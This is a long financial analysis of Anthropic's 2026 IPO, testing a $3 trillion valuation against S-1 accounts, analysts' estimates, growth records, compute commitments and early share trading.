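Rolfes expected the S-1 to settle the question of margins but not of revenue. The accounts broadly supported the margin assumption. According to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, computing took about 48 per cent of revenue in the second quarter and 58 per cent in the third. That left 52 and then 42 per cent, within or slightly above Rolfes's range.

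#### Valuations made after the S-1

*Why Morningstar Thinks Anthropic Is Worth $1.7 Trillion* (Khan, 2026) gave three valuations in November, after the filing became public. Morningstar, an investment research company, owns PitchBook, but its central estimate was about twice the top of PitchBook's base range from June. The revenue column in the table applies Khan's growth rates to 2026 sales of $60 billion.

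| Morningstar's case | Value | Yearly growth for five years | Revenue in 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | $500 billion | 22% | $160 billion |
| Base | $1.7 trillion | 47% | $410 billion |
| Bull | Slightly over $3 trillion | Over 60% | $630 billion or more |

The bull case is close to the $644 billion that the calculation above requires. Khan assumes that companies adopt AI rapidly, that Anthropic takes substantial business from OpenAI, Google and the makers of open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), and that it earns more from each unit of computing power. In five years, its sales would equal 14 per cent of all spending on software and IT services. Khan gives the company an uncertainty rating of "Very High", which seems right given that the bear case is a sixth of the bull case.

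Khan puts the base valuation at about 13 times 2027 sales and the bull valuation at 26 times, which oddly implies lower sales in the bull case (about $115 billion) than in the base case ($131 billion). The two multiples probably use different sales forecasts, so the growth rates are a better guide to Khan's assumptions.

Damodaran returned to the subject in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (2026), two days after the S-1 appeared. According to *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, he expected revenue of about $1 trillion by 2036 and valued Anthropic at $1.48 trillion. His revenue forecasts ranged from $200 billion in the worst case to $1.5 trillion in the best.

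Damodaran arrives at half of that $3 trillion, even though he assumes $1 trillion of revenue in ten years, almost exactly what the calculation above requires. He assumes an operating margin of 27.5 per cent, or about 21 per cent after tax at a rate of 25 per cent, so Anthropic would earn roughly $206 billion instead of $311 billion. His valuation also implies that investors would pay about 18 times those earnings in 2036, instead of 25. Someone could therefore agree with the investor about Anthropic's future revenue and still think $3 trillion is twice what the company is worth.

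Other estimates are much lower. New Constructs, an American research firm, called the listing the "most ridiculous IPO of 2026" and thought Anthropic might be worth $144 billion (Dina, 2026). The firm calculated that a $2 trillion valuation would require profits twice as large as Nvidia's by 2035. By the same reasoning, $3 trillion would require three times Nvidia's profits, or about $360 billion.

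Earlier in the year, Coatue, an investment firm that co-led Anthropic's February funding round and had a strong interest in a high valuation, projected that the company would be worth $1.995 trillion in 2030. The projection, in a presentation that Newcomer published, assumed 2031 revenue of $200 billion and a multiple of 41 times EBITDA, which is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. At that value, anyone who had invested at a $3 trillion valuation in 2026 would have lost a third of their money by 2030. But Anthropic now expects about $200 billion of revenue in 2028, three years earlier than Coatue did, so Coatue's projection may already be too low.

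Phalippou objects to the whole exercise. He argues that the inputs usually matter far more than the mathematics, and that nobody can forecast the cash flows of a company whose main product barely existed a few years ago. The range of results, from $144 billion to over $3 trillion, supports his argument. But a backward calculation shows what revenue and margins would justify a price, without predicting that the company will achieve them. A buyer can accept or reject those figures, and can check after each year's results whether the company is on track to reach them.

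### How rare such growth is

The historical records that Mauboussin and Callahan assembled give little reason to expect Anthropic to grow fast enough to be worth $3 trillion. It would need to grow 57 per cent a year for five years. That is lower than the 73 per cent OpenAI was forecasting, which no large company in the records had matched. But it is ten times the average for companies that started with around $10 billion in sales, and Anthropic would be starting from $68 billion.

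Their records end in 2024, and one company has since come close to OpenAI's forecast. Nvidia's sales rose from $16.7 billion in its 2021 financial year to $215.9 billion in 2026, or 67 per cent a year. It is therefore possible for a large company to grow 57 per cent a year for five years, although Nvidia began with a quarter of Anthropic's present revenue and benefited from the AI boom.

Amazon grew from a similar starting size over ten years. Its sales rose from $61 billion in 2012 to $514 billion in 2022, or 24 per cent a year. At that pace, Anthropic would have revenue of about $570 billion in 2036, little more than half of the $1.04 trillion it needs.

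*Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates what a buyer at $2 trillion would earn over ten years if, after next year, Anthropic's revenue grew as fast as Alphabet's did in its best decade from a similar size. If the third-quarter slowdown continued, next year's revenue would be near $82 billion and the buyer would earn 2.2 to 4.5 per cent a year, less than on US government bonds. If next year's revenue were about $193 billion, the buyer would earn 11.4 to 13.9 per cent a year.

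A buyer at $3 trillion would earn about 4 percentage points less each year if the company performed the same. The return would be roughly zero or a small loss in the weak case, and 7 to 9 per cent in the strong case. Even the strong case would miss the required 10 per cent, and it assumes that Anthropic reaches $193 billion a year earlier than the company projected.

### The $30 trillion market

Anthropic's supporters would answer that AI differs from the businesses in those records because it can do work that companies now pay people to do. In August, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company was preparing to tell investors that its total addressable market was worth more than $30 trillion. Nolan defines the term as the yearly revenue a company could theoretically make if it captured its whole market. For Larch, the invented booking-software company, that would be the number of dental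 practices multiplied by what each would pay in a year. If 200,000 practices would each pay $500, the market would be worth $100 million, and Larch's $10 million of revenue would be a tenth of it.

Anthropic bases its figure on the work that AI models could do. Brunicki, the venture capitalist, told Nolan that when Claude writes code from start to finish, its market is arguably the labour market for that code. Such work across law, accounting, engineering and other fields adds up to roughly the output of the American economy, or a quarter of the world's.

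Revenue of $1.04 trillion is only 3.5 per cent of $30 trillion, but an AI company can't usually charge what the work used to cost. Suppose a clinic pays a bookkeeper $50,000 a year, and an AI model can do the same job. If a rival offers an equally good model for $5,000, the clinic will pay about $5,000. The clinic, and perhaps its patients, would keep the other $45,000. If AI companies could charge a tenth of the wages they replaced, a $30 trillion market would shrink to $3 trillion, and Anthropic would need about a third of it.

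Large estimates of this kind are common before a listing. SpaceX claimed a market of $28.5 trillion, and in 2019 Uber claimed one of $6 trillion by valuing every mile people travel by private car or public transport. Damodaran called bankers' $22 trillion estimate for SpaceX's AI business "more hallucination than estimate". Brunicki expects professional investors to treat Anthropic's figure as a mission statement and build their own cash-flow models, while small investors are more likely to take it at face value.

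Customers' actual spending is better evidence of room to grow. Khan notes that Fortune 500 companies that spend more than $100,000 a year on Claude devote less than 0.1 per cent of their total expenditure to it, and that nearly half of the Fortune 500 are not active customers. If those customers raised their spending tenfold, Claude would still make up about 1 per cent of their costs or less. That seems plausible for many businesses, provided the models replace work that costs more.

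*Chasing New Frontiers* (Khan, 2026) adds that companies have paid extra for the best software for more than two decades, and that each new model ability opens another kind of work to sell to. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $197 million to about $16.9 billion in seven quarters, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The company also hopes to use its models to build better ones. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes this as the core of Anthropic's business plan and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the effort fails. Success could bring growth that no historical record would predict, but rivals are attempting the same thing.

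### Cheaper models and capped budgets

Customers already have cheaper options. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, charged $5.22 for its V4-Pro model to read a million tokens (pieces of words) and write another million. OpenAI charged $35 for the same amount with GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's prices were close to OpenAI's. Damodaran attributes Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth partly to some businesses switching to cheaper open models, and also to OpenAI's gains in market share and a shortage of computing power.

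A price war would hurt Anthropic's profits much more than its sales. Suppose it sells $100 of answers at a cost of $70, for a pre-tax profit of $30. If it has to cut its price by 20 per cent to keep the customer, revenue falls to $80, costs stay at $70, and profit falls by two thirds, to $10. It would then have to sell three times as many answers to earn the original $30.

Customers have also begun to limit what they spend. Briefly in 2026, some companies encouraged employees to use as many tokens as they could, a practice called "tokenmaxxing". R&D World reports that businesses from Uber to Microsoft found the cost unsustainable and set caps. Part of the revenue growth that investors were extrapolating in August may therefore have come from use that customers later decided was not worth the money. Anthropic also depends heavily on its five largest customers, which provide a quarter of its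 revenue.

Khan and Rolfes both think the danger from cheap models is limited. Rolfes estimates that a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of model ability, loses half its value within six to twelve months, but thinks customers stay because they have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into their systems. Open-weight models come close on the tests but don't offer the same support. Khan and Rolfes are probably right about large companies with complicated software. But simpler tasks are easier to move to another model, and a $3 trillion valuation requires most of the growth to come from work Anthropic doesn't yet do, where no customer is tied to it.

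Its rivals also have far more money than most challengers. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned in June that Anthropic's lead could be fleeting, and pointed to Google's plan to raise $80 billion for AI. Evan Schlossman of Neostellar Capital, which owns a stake in OpenAI, told Gerut that no AI company had enough computing power to serve everyone if all customers switched to it at once, so one company was unlikely to dominate. This shortage of computing power also helps Anthropic keep its prices up, but only until the data centres now under construction are ready.

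### Paying for every company as if it will win

Bradford Cornell and Aswath Damodaran call the mistake investors tend to make in this situation the "big market delusion". Damodaran's lecture slides explain that nothing excites a young business more than the prospect of a large new market. Such a market attracts many companies, and the founders and backers of each are confident that theirs will be among the winners and price it accordingly. Each price may look reasonable by itself, but the companies can't all win the same customers.

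Suppose five companies enter a market that will one day have sales of $100 billion a year, and the investors in each expect it to win 40 per cent. Together, the investors have paid for $200 billion of annual sales. Even if they are right about the size of the market, the average company will make half the sales its investors paid for. Investors can therefore lose money on the group even if the technology succeeds.

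In August, Damodaran applied this reasoning to AI. He put the combined value of all AI product and service companies at $5 trillion, including Anthropic at $2 trillion, and assumed an average operating margin of 20 per cent. The companies would need $5 trillion of revenue in ten years to justify that total. If Anthropic were valued at $3 trillion instead, they would need about $6 trillion, or 5 per cent of the world's current economic output.

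The argument applies to the total, so it can't show that any particular company is too expensive. If one company wins most of the market, its shares may turn out to have been cheap. Damodaran's valuation of $1.48 trillion assumes that Anthropic will be one of the world's largest companies by revenue. To justify a price of $3 trillion, Anthropic would have to be that large and also considerably more profitable than Damodaran expects, in a market where Google, OpenAI and the Chinese laboratories all have reasons to cut their prices.

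## What happened to the valuation once the accounts were public?

In September 2026, the PitchBook analyst Rolfes pointed out in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* that investors still lacked audited earnings, gross margin, cash flow and any measure of how much revenue came from the largest customers. Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, about ten weeks after the investor's remark. The accounts stopped at the end of June, and the company left the share price blank. A week later, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added unaudited third-quarter results.

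The $3 trillion figure depended on Anthropic reaching a revenue run-rate of $100 billion by December and on public investors paying 30 times that. Few would pay so much unless they also expected growth to stay fast and computing costs to take a smaller share of revenue.

### Growth slowed in dollars as well as percentages

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, about twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier. But Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that quarterly growth had fallen from about 144 per cent to 47 per cent. The first-quarter figures below are the half-year totals in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) minus the second-quarter figures.

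| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Increase on the previous quarter | – | $6.8 billion | $5.4 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7 billion | $974 million | −$567 million |

Percentage growth usually falls as a company gets larger, but here the dollar increase shrank too. That weakens the case for a multiple of 30.

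Third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion, about a third less than the $100 billion backers expected by December. The run-rate is a fairer comparison because it measures the business at one date. Anthropic put it at $81 billion on 31 October, and Ehsan calculates that it was about $71 billion a month earlier. The February, March and April figures below come from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

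| 2026 | Run-rate | Average monthly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| February | $14 billion | – |
| March | $19 billion | 36% |
| April | $30 billion | 58% |
| May | $47 billion | 57% |
| End of July | $65 billion | 18% |
| End of September | $71 billion | 5% |
| End of October | $81 billion | 14% |

The backers' lower forecast, a run-rate of $100 billion by the end of December, was still within reach. It required growth of 11 per cent a month in November and December. Growth at October's pace would take the run-rate to about $105 billion, while growth at the pace of August and September would leave it at about $88 billion. The higher forecast, $120 billion, required growth of almost 22 per cent a month, which Anthropic had not managed since May.

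A run-rate for the end of December would depend mostly on sales over the previous 28 days, which include Christmas, and the company cautioned that holidays can affect the figure. It also warned that run-rate growth would slow, possibly sharply.

#### Rivals explain the slowdown better than export controls do

In August, two investors blamed the export controls for slower growth in June. The accounts give this explanation little support. Revenue for the second quarter, which includes June, was $11.6 billion, above the company's projection of at least $10.9 billion. The run-rate grew by an average of 18 per cent a month across June and July. Growth was weakest in August and September, although the same investors said business had recovered by then.

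The controls may have had a delayed effect if some customers tried a rival's model in June and later moved their work to it. The published results don't show whether this happened, because they don't report June separately from the rest of the quarter.

Mowshowitz offers other reasons for the weak third quarter. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, the data-retention rules for the Fable model put some off, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Some people also think that customers use less AI in the summer. This is one commentator's reading, but it fits the dates better than the government order does. If it is right, a $3 trillion valuation is also less likely, because growth held back by the order could return when the order ended, whereas rivals will keep releasing better models.

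Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter, and October's figures suggest that it did. Anthropic also wrote in the amended filing that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of AI dramatically speeding up progress. If AI speeds up the company's research, its models could improve faster than investors expect. But meeting the definition would also trigger extra safety rules, which could delay releases.

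### Why an operating profit became a loss

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, more than the $559 million it had expected. In the third quarter, operating costs rose by 66 per cent, from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million.

Anthropic mainly blamed $5 billion of computing bought under short-term contracts, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year deals, and $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. The donation charge has little to do with the cost of selling AI, and without it Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

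The short-term computing matters more, because Anthropic needed it to serve customers and develop models. The company expects to replace it with cheaper capacity from Anthropic Direct, its own dedicated infrastructure. If long-term contracts had cut the bill by a third, for example, Anthropic would have saved $1.7 billion, or 10 per cent of its revenue. A buyer can reasonably expect some of that saving, but the saving depends on new data centres opening on time.

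Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating profit, which leaves out the donation charges and employees' pay in shares. This rose slightly to $2.5 billion, but as a share of revenue it fell from 19 per cent to 15 per cent. The pay in shares, about $1 billion, is still a cost to shareholders. Even with these charges left out, the margin was less than half the 40 per cent pre-tax margin assumed in the $3 trillion calculation.

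#### The gross margin fell

Sacra's estimates of computing's share of revenue imply that computing costs rose from about $5.5 billion in the second quarter to $9.8 billion in the third. That increase of roughly $4.3 billion used up most of the $5.4 billion in extra revenue, leaving about 21 cents of each additional dollar for everything else.

If Sacra's figure includes the cost of training new models, the third-quarter gross margin was higher than the 42 per cent it implies. The trend still counts against the investor's case, because computing costs grew considerably faster than sales.

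Falling prices added to the pressure. Nolan reports that cheaper new models and contractual discounts made third-quarter revenue about $600 million lower than it would have been at second-quarter prices. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52 per cent instead of 47, assuming the same usage of Claude. The $600 million was slightly more than the operating loss.

### A $23.3 billion loss that cost almost no cash

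Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was $23.3 billion. Of this, $21.9 billion was an accounting charge, mostly for convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

Suppose that Larch, the invented booking-software company, borrowed $1 million when its shares cost $10 each, and the lender can convert the loan into 100,000 shares. The shares now cost $30, so the lender's claim is worth $3 million. Larch has to record the extra $2 million as a loss, although it has paid nothing, and the loss grows as its share price rises.

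Anthropic's charge also arose from a rise in its valuation, so the same kind of rise that had added to Amazon's earnings reduced Anthropic's.

The charge was even larger in the first half of the year, when the net loss was $80.7 billion. Mowshowitz points out that cash flow over those six months was a positive $3.9 billion, and that the notes had in effect already become shares. Those shares dilute existing shareholders, but a valuation that counts every share already includes that dilution. The loss therefore does little to weaken the case for $3 trillion.

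### What the filing revealed about customers

More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, up from just over 950 a year earlier. Rijo adds that more than 1,900 of them had each brought in over $1 million, and about 250 over $10 million.

Anthropic's five largest customers still account for a quarter of its revenue. The company took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so their share would be about $8.3 billion, or an average of $1.7 billion each. Losing one customer of that size would cut revenue by 5 per cent.

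The best evidence for continued growth was net revenue retention, which compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same customers spent a year ago. If the dentists who paid Larch $1 million last year pay it $1.1 million this year, Larch's retention is 110 per cent. Anthropic's was about 900 per cent. Its existing customers had evidently found far more work for Claude after trying it, as the investor's growth assumption requires. But no company can keep that up for long, because at that rate a customer spending $1 million a year would be spending $81 million a year two years later.

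Customers who pay by usage can also cut their spending quickly without cancelling anything. Usage fees made up 79 per cent of revenue in the first nine months, and subscriptions made up the rest, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). This makes the revenue less secure than a software company's yearly subscriptions, which is a reason to pay a lower multiple for it.

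Anthropic may also not want some of this revenue. It disclosed that customers it had flagged accounted for 5 to 7 per cent of revenue, and that stricter enforcement might slow its growth. If the same share applies to the October run-rate, $4 billion to $6 billion of it came from flagged customers. At 30 times revenue, that revenue would be worth $120 billion to $170 billion.

In June, Futurum Group had named sales through Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as something to check in the S-1. Those sales turned out to make up nearly half of Anthropic's revenue. If the cloud providers keep a fifth of each payment, OpenAI's accounting method, which leaves out their share, would lower Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue from $68 billion to about $61 billion. That makes a revenue multiple of 30 harder to defend.

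### $895 billion of future spending

Anthropic also disclosed that it had committed itself to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. The total had grown fast. In October, Reuters had reviewed a confidential prospectus that described at least $518 billion over a decade, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $16.8 Billion Revenue Shapes Proposed IPO Debate* (2026) relayed. By the time the company set a price range for its shares, the figure was nearly $901 billion, according to Singh, in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*

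About $447.5 billion of the $895.4 billion falls in the years through 2030, and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic may be able to avoid part of it, since contracts worth $213.8 billion either include a right to cancel or depend on conditions not yet met. But the $895.4 billion excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that the company expects to pay under contracts with no fixed sum. Some contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning Anthropic may have to pay for computing it doesn't use.

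The table compares the spending due by the end of 2030 with the revenue Anthropic would take in over the same period if revenue grew steadily from its third-quarter level.

| Yearly revenue growth | Total revenue to the end of 2030 | Commitments as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 57%, as a $3 trillion price requires | $920 billion | 49% |
| 47%, Morningstar's base case | $765 billion | 59% |
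| 22%, Morningstar's bear case | $465 billion | 96% |

Even if Anthropic grew fast enough to justify a $3 trillion valuation, the computing commitments it has signed so far would equal about half of its revenue. If it kept 40 per cent of revenue as pre-tax profit, it would have 11 per cent left for everything else. In the bear case, it would spend almost all of its revenue on computing unless it used its cancellation rights or found someone else to take the spare capacity.

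Anthropic has about $69.8 billion in payments due in the twelve months from 30 September, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. Some of those payments may be for equipment or capacity that it will use for years, so they may not all count as costs in the first year.

The company can afford to wait for growth. It had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and the share sale in November added well over $100 billion. The contracts also address a shortage of computing that was limiting sales and forcing the company into expensive short-term deals, so they support the assumption that Anthropic can keep growing. But shareholders take on a large fixed cost, which will magnify their gains if demand arrives and their losses if it doesn't.

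### From $2 trillion to $83 a share

Talk of a $2 trillion valuation lasted until mid-October, with Euronews' *Anthropic revenue jumps 46% ahead of $2 trillion IPO bid* (2026) still using the figure on 15 October. On 14 October, Anthropic showed its third-quarter revenue to potential investors at a private meeting in San Francisco. Chief financial officer Krishna Rao and other executives tried to calm worries about slower growth, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO*. The Information's *Anthropic’s Rapid But Slowing Growth Could Weigh on IPO Valuation* reported that some attendees left expecting the company to restrain its valuation target.

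Within days, some investors were discussing a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. In early November, The Straits Times cited reports of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. On 10 November Anthropic offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which valued the whole company at $1.26 trillion to $1.4 trillion. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that different terms had gone out to banks the night before and were withdrawn within hours. The final offer was slightly smaller and cheaper than the withdrawn one.

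Parekh traces the valuation being discussed from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion and then to about $1 trillion before the range appeared. Part of the apparent fall came from the choice of share count. At $78 a share, the valuation was $1.02 trillion counting only the shares already issued, about half of August's $2 trillion. Including the promised shares raised it to $1.4 trillion, a fall of only 30 per cent.

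Anthropic sold more shares than it had proposed, and at a higher price. On 17 November, the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still listed 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The next day Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 and raised the number of shares to 980 million. The banks then used their option to buy another 147 million.

Public buyers paid $93.5 billion, of which Anthropic received $91.6 billion before fees. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price to seven companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC's investment arm (Anthropic, 2026). These purchases are weaker evidence of the shares' value than the public purchases, because most of the seven companies supply chips or computing to the AI industry and may get some of the money back as sales.

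Existing shareholders sold only 2 per cent of the shares in the public offering, worth just under $2 billion. The backers who had talked to the Financial Times in August therefore still had most of their gains on paper.

At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, or 18 times its October run-rate. Professional investors had paid 20 to 21 times run-rate in May. The investor's forecast depended on the multiple rising to 30, but it fell at the IPO.

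#### Reasons for the lower price

The best evidence points to slower growth. The Information's account came from people at the October meeting, and the $1.5 trillion figure began to circulate within days of that meeting. The Information's *Did Anthropic Miss Its Peak IPO Moment?* argued that the company had waited too long to list, an opinion that the later rise in the shares has made less convincing.

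Slower growth may not explain the whole fall. Mowshowitz observed that bettors on prediction markets marked Anthropic down by only about 4 per cent on the third-quarter news, since they already knew about the company's difficulties, whereas the gap between $2 trillion and $1.5 trillion is 25 per cent. Some of the difference may be because the August figure was what existing shareholders hoped for.

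Just before the sale, CNBC listed several shocks to the AI industry, and the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* repeated the list. Voters had turned against AI in the midterm elections, Nvidia had removed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and rising interest rates threatened data-centre developers with heavy debts. These events came too late to explain why investors were discussing $1.5 trillion in October. They may have contributed to the cautious price range in November, but Anthropic sold its shares above that range while the bad news was still recent.

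### The first two weeks of trading

The shares began trading on 19 November. The market values in the table include all the shares Anthropic has issued or promised, about 18 billion. The share count follows from the prices and valuations in ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

| Date | Share price | Market value |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer price | $83 | $1.49 trillion |
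| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | $2.01 trillion |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $1.75 trillion |
| Within a week of listing | Below $83 | Below $1.49 trillion |
| Early December, close | $119.68 | $2.16 trillion |

The first valuation above $2 trillion lasted for minutes. Trading opened shortly before noon in New York, and by 12.17 pm the price was $96, according to Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News*. By then about 312 million shares had changed hands, almost a third of the 980 million in the original offering. The shares closed 13 per cent below their opening price.

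*Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported a high of $123.18 and the early December close in the table. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) put the shares about 45 per cent above the offer price on 4 December. The backers who had expected a $2 trillion valuation correctly predicted where the shares would trade within a few weeks of listing, although Anthropic had sold them at a valuation a quarter lower.

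#### Why the shares fell and then recovered

There is commentary on why the shares fell in the first week, but little evidence. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*, pointed to the company's governance and the supply of shares. A general decline can't explain the whole week, because shares in AI infrastructure companies were surging on Huang's return as Anthropic's slid. Governance is also a doubtful explanation. Anthropic had described the founders' voting control on the first page of its S-1 in October, so people who paid $83 could have known about it. A simpler possibility is that some of those who got shares at the offer price sold them for a quick profit, but nobody has published the trading records that would show this.

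The recovery was just as abrupt. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, mentioned support from analysts and the coming launch of futures, which are contracts to trade at a set price on a later date. Moadel also warned that the price could fall upon the expiry of lock-ups, which are agreements that stop insiders from selling for a time after an IPO. Their expiry matters more because few shares are tradable.

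Trouble at OpenAI is a stronger reason to value Anthropic highly. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and 20 per cent less than it had hoped. Sources blamed the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2. OpenAI also made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, compared with Anthropic's $567 million.

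If customers were choosing Claude over OpenAI's models, that would support the assumption that Anthropic can keep growing and hold its prices. But the 34 per cent rally was over by 2 December, and Landymore's and Forlini's articles appeared on 4 December, so they can't have started it. Some investors may have heard of OpenAI's difficulties earlier, or noticed them as OpenAI customers. The reports could also mean that OpenAI's customers stopped increasing their spending because they had all the AI they needed, and that Anthropic's will eventually do the same.

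### What $3 trillion means for one share

With about 18 billion shares, a $3 trillion valuation comes to a little over $166 a share, which is twice the offer price and about 39 per cent above the early December close. Google Finance's first-day market value of $1.27 trillion at $96 a share implies that only about 13.2 billion shares had been issued, and with that count the price would be about $227. The larger count is the better guide because it includes promised shares, whose holders will also own part of the company.

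A price target is an analyst's forecast of a share's price, usually a year ahead. The table lists two targets alongside the earlier estimates of the company's value, converted at 18 billion shares.

| Source | Price per share | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| New Constructs | $8 | $144 billion |
| Morningstar, bear case | $28 | $500 billion |
| Damodaran | $82 | $1.48 trillion |
| Morningstar, base case | $94 | $1.7 trillion |
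| Wedbush, price target | $120 | $2.16 trillion |
| The investor in August | $166–167 | $3 trillion |
| Target reported by BFM Bourse | $300 | $5.4 trillion |

Damodaran's estimate is within a dollar of the offer price. Wedbush, an American broker, set a target that the shares had nearly reached by early December, so it implied almost no further gain for a new buyer. The $300 target, which the French financial news site BFM Bourse reported, is the only figure in the table higher than the investor's. At 30 times revenue, it would require a run-rate of $180 billion, close to what Anthropic had projected for 2028.

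In early December the shares traded at about 27 times the October run-rate, which was much closer to the investor's multiple than the IPO's 18 times had been. The multiple of the current run-rate was probably lower, because revenue had presumably grown since October. If the run-rate reaches $100 billion by the end of the year and the share price stays near $120, the multiple will be about 22. The August revenue forecast would then have been right, but the company would still be worth about $840 billion less than the investor expected.

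## Are markets changing, as the column's headline says?

In its headline, The Irish Times treated the $3 trillion figure as a sign that markets are changing. Markets did change in some ways in 2026. SpaceX and Anthropic each raised more money in an IPO than any company had before, and the firms that run stock indexes rewrote their rules so that index funds would buy such companies within weeks of listing. But investors were trading private companies' shares with little information long before Anthropic existed.

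### Larger at listing, but not always older

A common complaint is that companies now stay private longer, so private investors get most of the growth. The Irish Times' *Why Anthropic’s IPO is nothing like Google’s* (2026) compared the two companies in the week before Anthropic's shares began trading. The figures below for money raised exclude the extra shares that banks had an option to buy.

| | Google, August 2004 | SpaceX, June 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
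|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Nearly 6 years | 24 years | 5 years |
| Value at the IPO price | $23 billion | $1.77 trillion | $1.49 trillion |
| Money raised | $1.7 billion | $75 billion | $81 billion |
| Multiple of last full year's revenue | 16 | 95 | Over 200 |
| Result | Profit of $106 million in 2003 | Loss | Loss |

SpaceX did wait a long time to list, but Anthropic was slightly younger than Google. The revenue multiples exaggerate the difference between Google and Anthropic because Anthropic's sales were much smaller in 2025 than in 2026. Measured against the latest quarter's revenue multiplied by four, Google listed at about 8 times and Anthropic at about 22 times.

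A trillion-dollar listing wasn't quite new either. ABC News counted Anthropic as the second company to start trading above $1 trillion, after SpaceX, but Saudi Aramco had listed at $1.7 trillion in 2019. The amounts raised were new, with SpaceX and Anthropic each bringing in about three times as much as the next largest IPO, which raised $26.5 billion for the South Korean chipmaker SK Hynix in July 2026.

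Google's early backers made enormous gains before its 2004 IPO, as Anthropic's did before 2026, but Google had more room left to grow when it went public. Its parent company, Alphabet, was worth $4.55 trillion in August 2026, nearly 200 times Google's value at its IPO. To grow as much, Anthropic would have to reach almost $300 trillion, about two and a half times the world's yearly economic output. Anthropic's valuation had already risen 24-fold between March 2025 and the IPO, partly because new investors had put in cash. The gains from that rise went to venture capital firms, sovereign wealth funds, large technology companies and employees.

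Ordinary savers were not completely shut out. Anyone with a fund that held Amazon or Alphabet indirectly owned a small part of Anthropic, because both companies had stakes in it. Some savers could also buy shares at the IPO price. Shopifreaks' *S&P Dow Jones Indices refuses to fast-track SpaceX and Anthropic* (2026), drawing on a Fortune report, noted that SpaceX was setting aside up to 30 per cent of its offering for individual buyers.

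### Prices formed before the accounts are public

A few eager buyers can set the price of a private company. Suppose 20 people each want 1,000 shares in Larch, the invented booking-software company. Five would pay $50 a share and the other 15 would pay $30. If employees offer only 5,000 shares, they can sell them all for $50, and Larch appears to be worth $50 million. If they offered 20,000, they would have to accept $30 for the last of them, and Larch would appear to be worth $30 million.

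On a stock exchange, someone who thinks $50 is too high for a share can borrow shares, sell them and hope to buy them back for less. This is called short selling, and it is close to impossible with private shares. People who think a private company is overpriced can only decline to buy, so their opinion barely affects the price.

This gets worse when a company doesn't publish its accounts. A buyer who can't see Larch's profits may treat the last sale at $50 as information about what the company is worth and offer $55. The next buyer then sees $55. All of these prices may stem from the opinions of the same five enthusiasts, even though each looks like independent evidence.

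Few people can buy shares in private companies, because American rules reserve most private sales for institutions and wealthy individuals, and the company can often block a transfer. According to a Business Insider article reposted on a forum as *Seems pretty clear Claude is winning this AI race*, the sellers are current or former employees and early investors. One Anthropic shareholder had offered to sell at a valuation of $1.15 trillion. Analytics Insight's *SpaceX IPO Hype Builds as FTSE Russell Opens Faster Index Path* describes products that follow a private company's price without making the buyer an owner. These let more people bet on the price but give them no claim on the company's profits.

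Private trading before a listing is not new. Investors traded Facebook's shares this way before it listed in 2012. But the sums have grown, and the public now has less time to study a company's accounts before its shares start trading. Google published its registration document in late April 2004, almost four months before its shares began trading, while Anthropic published its own only 24 days before trading began.

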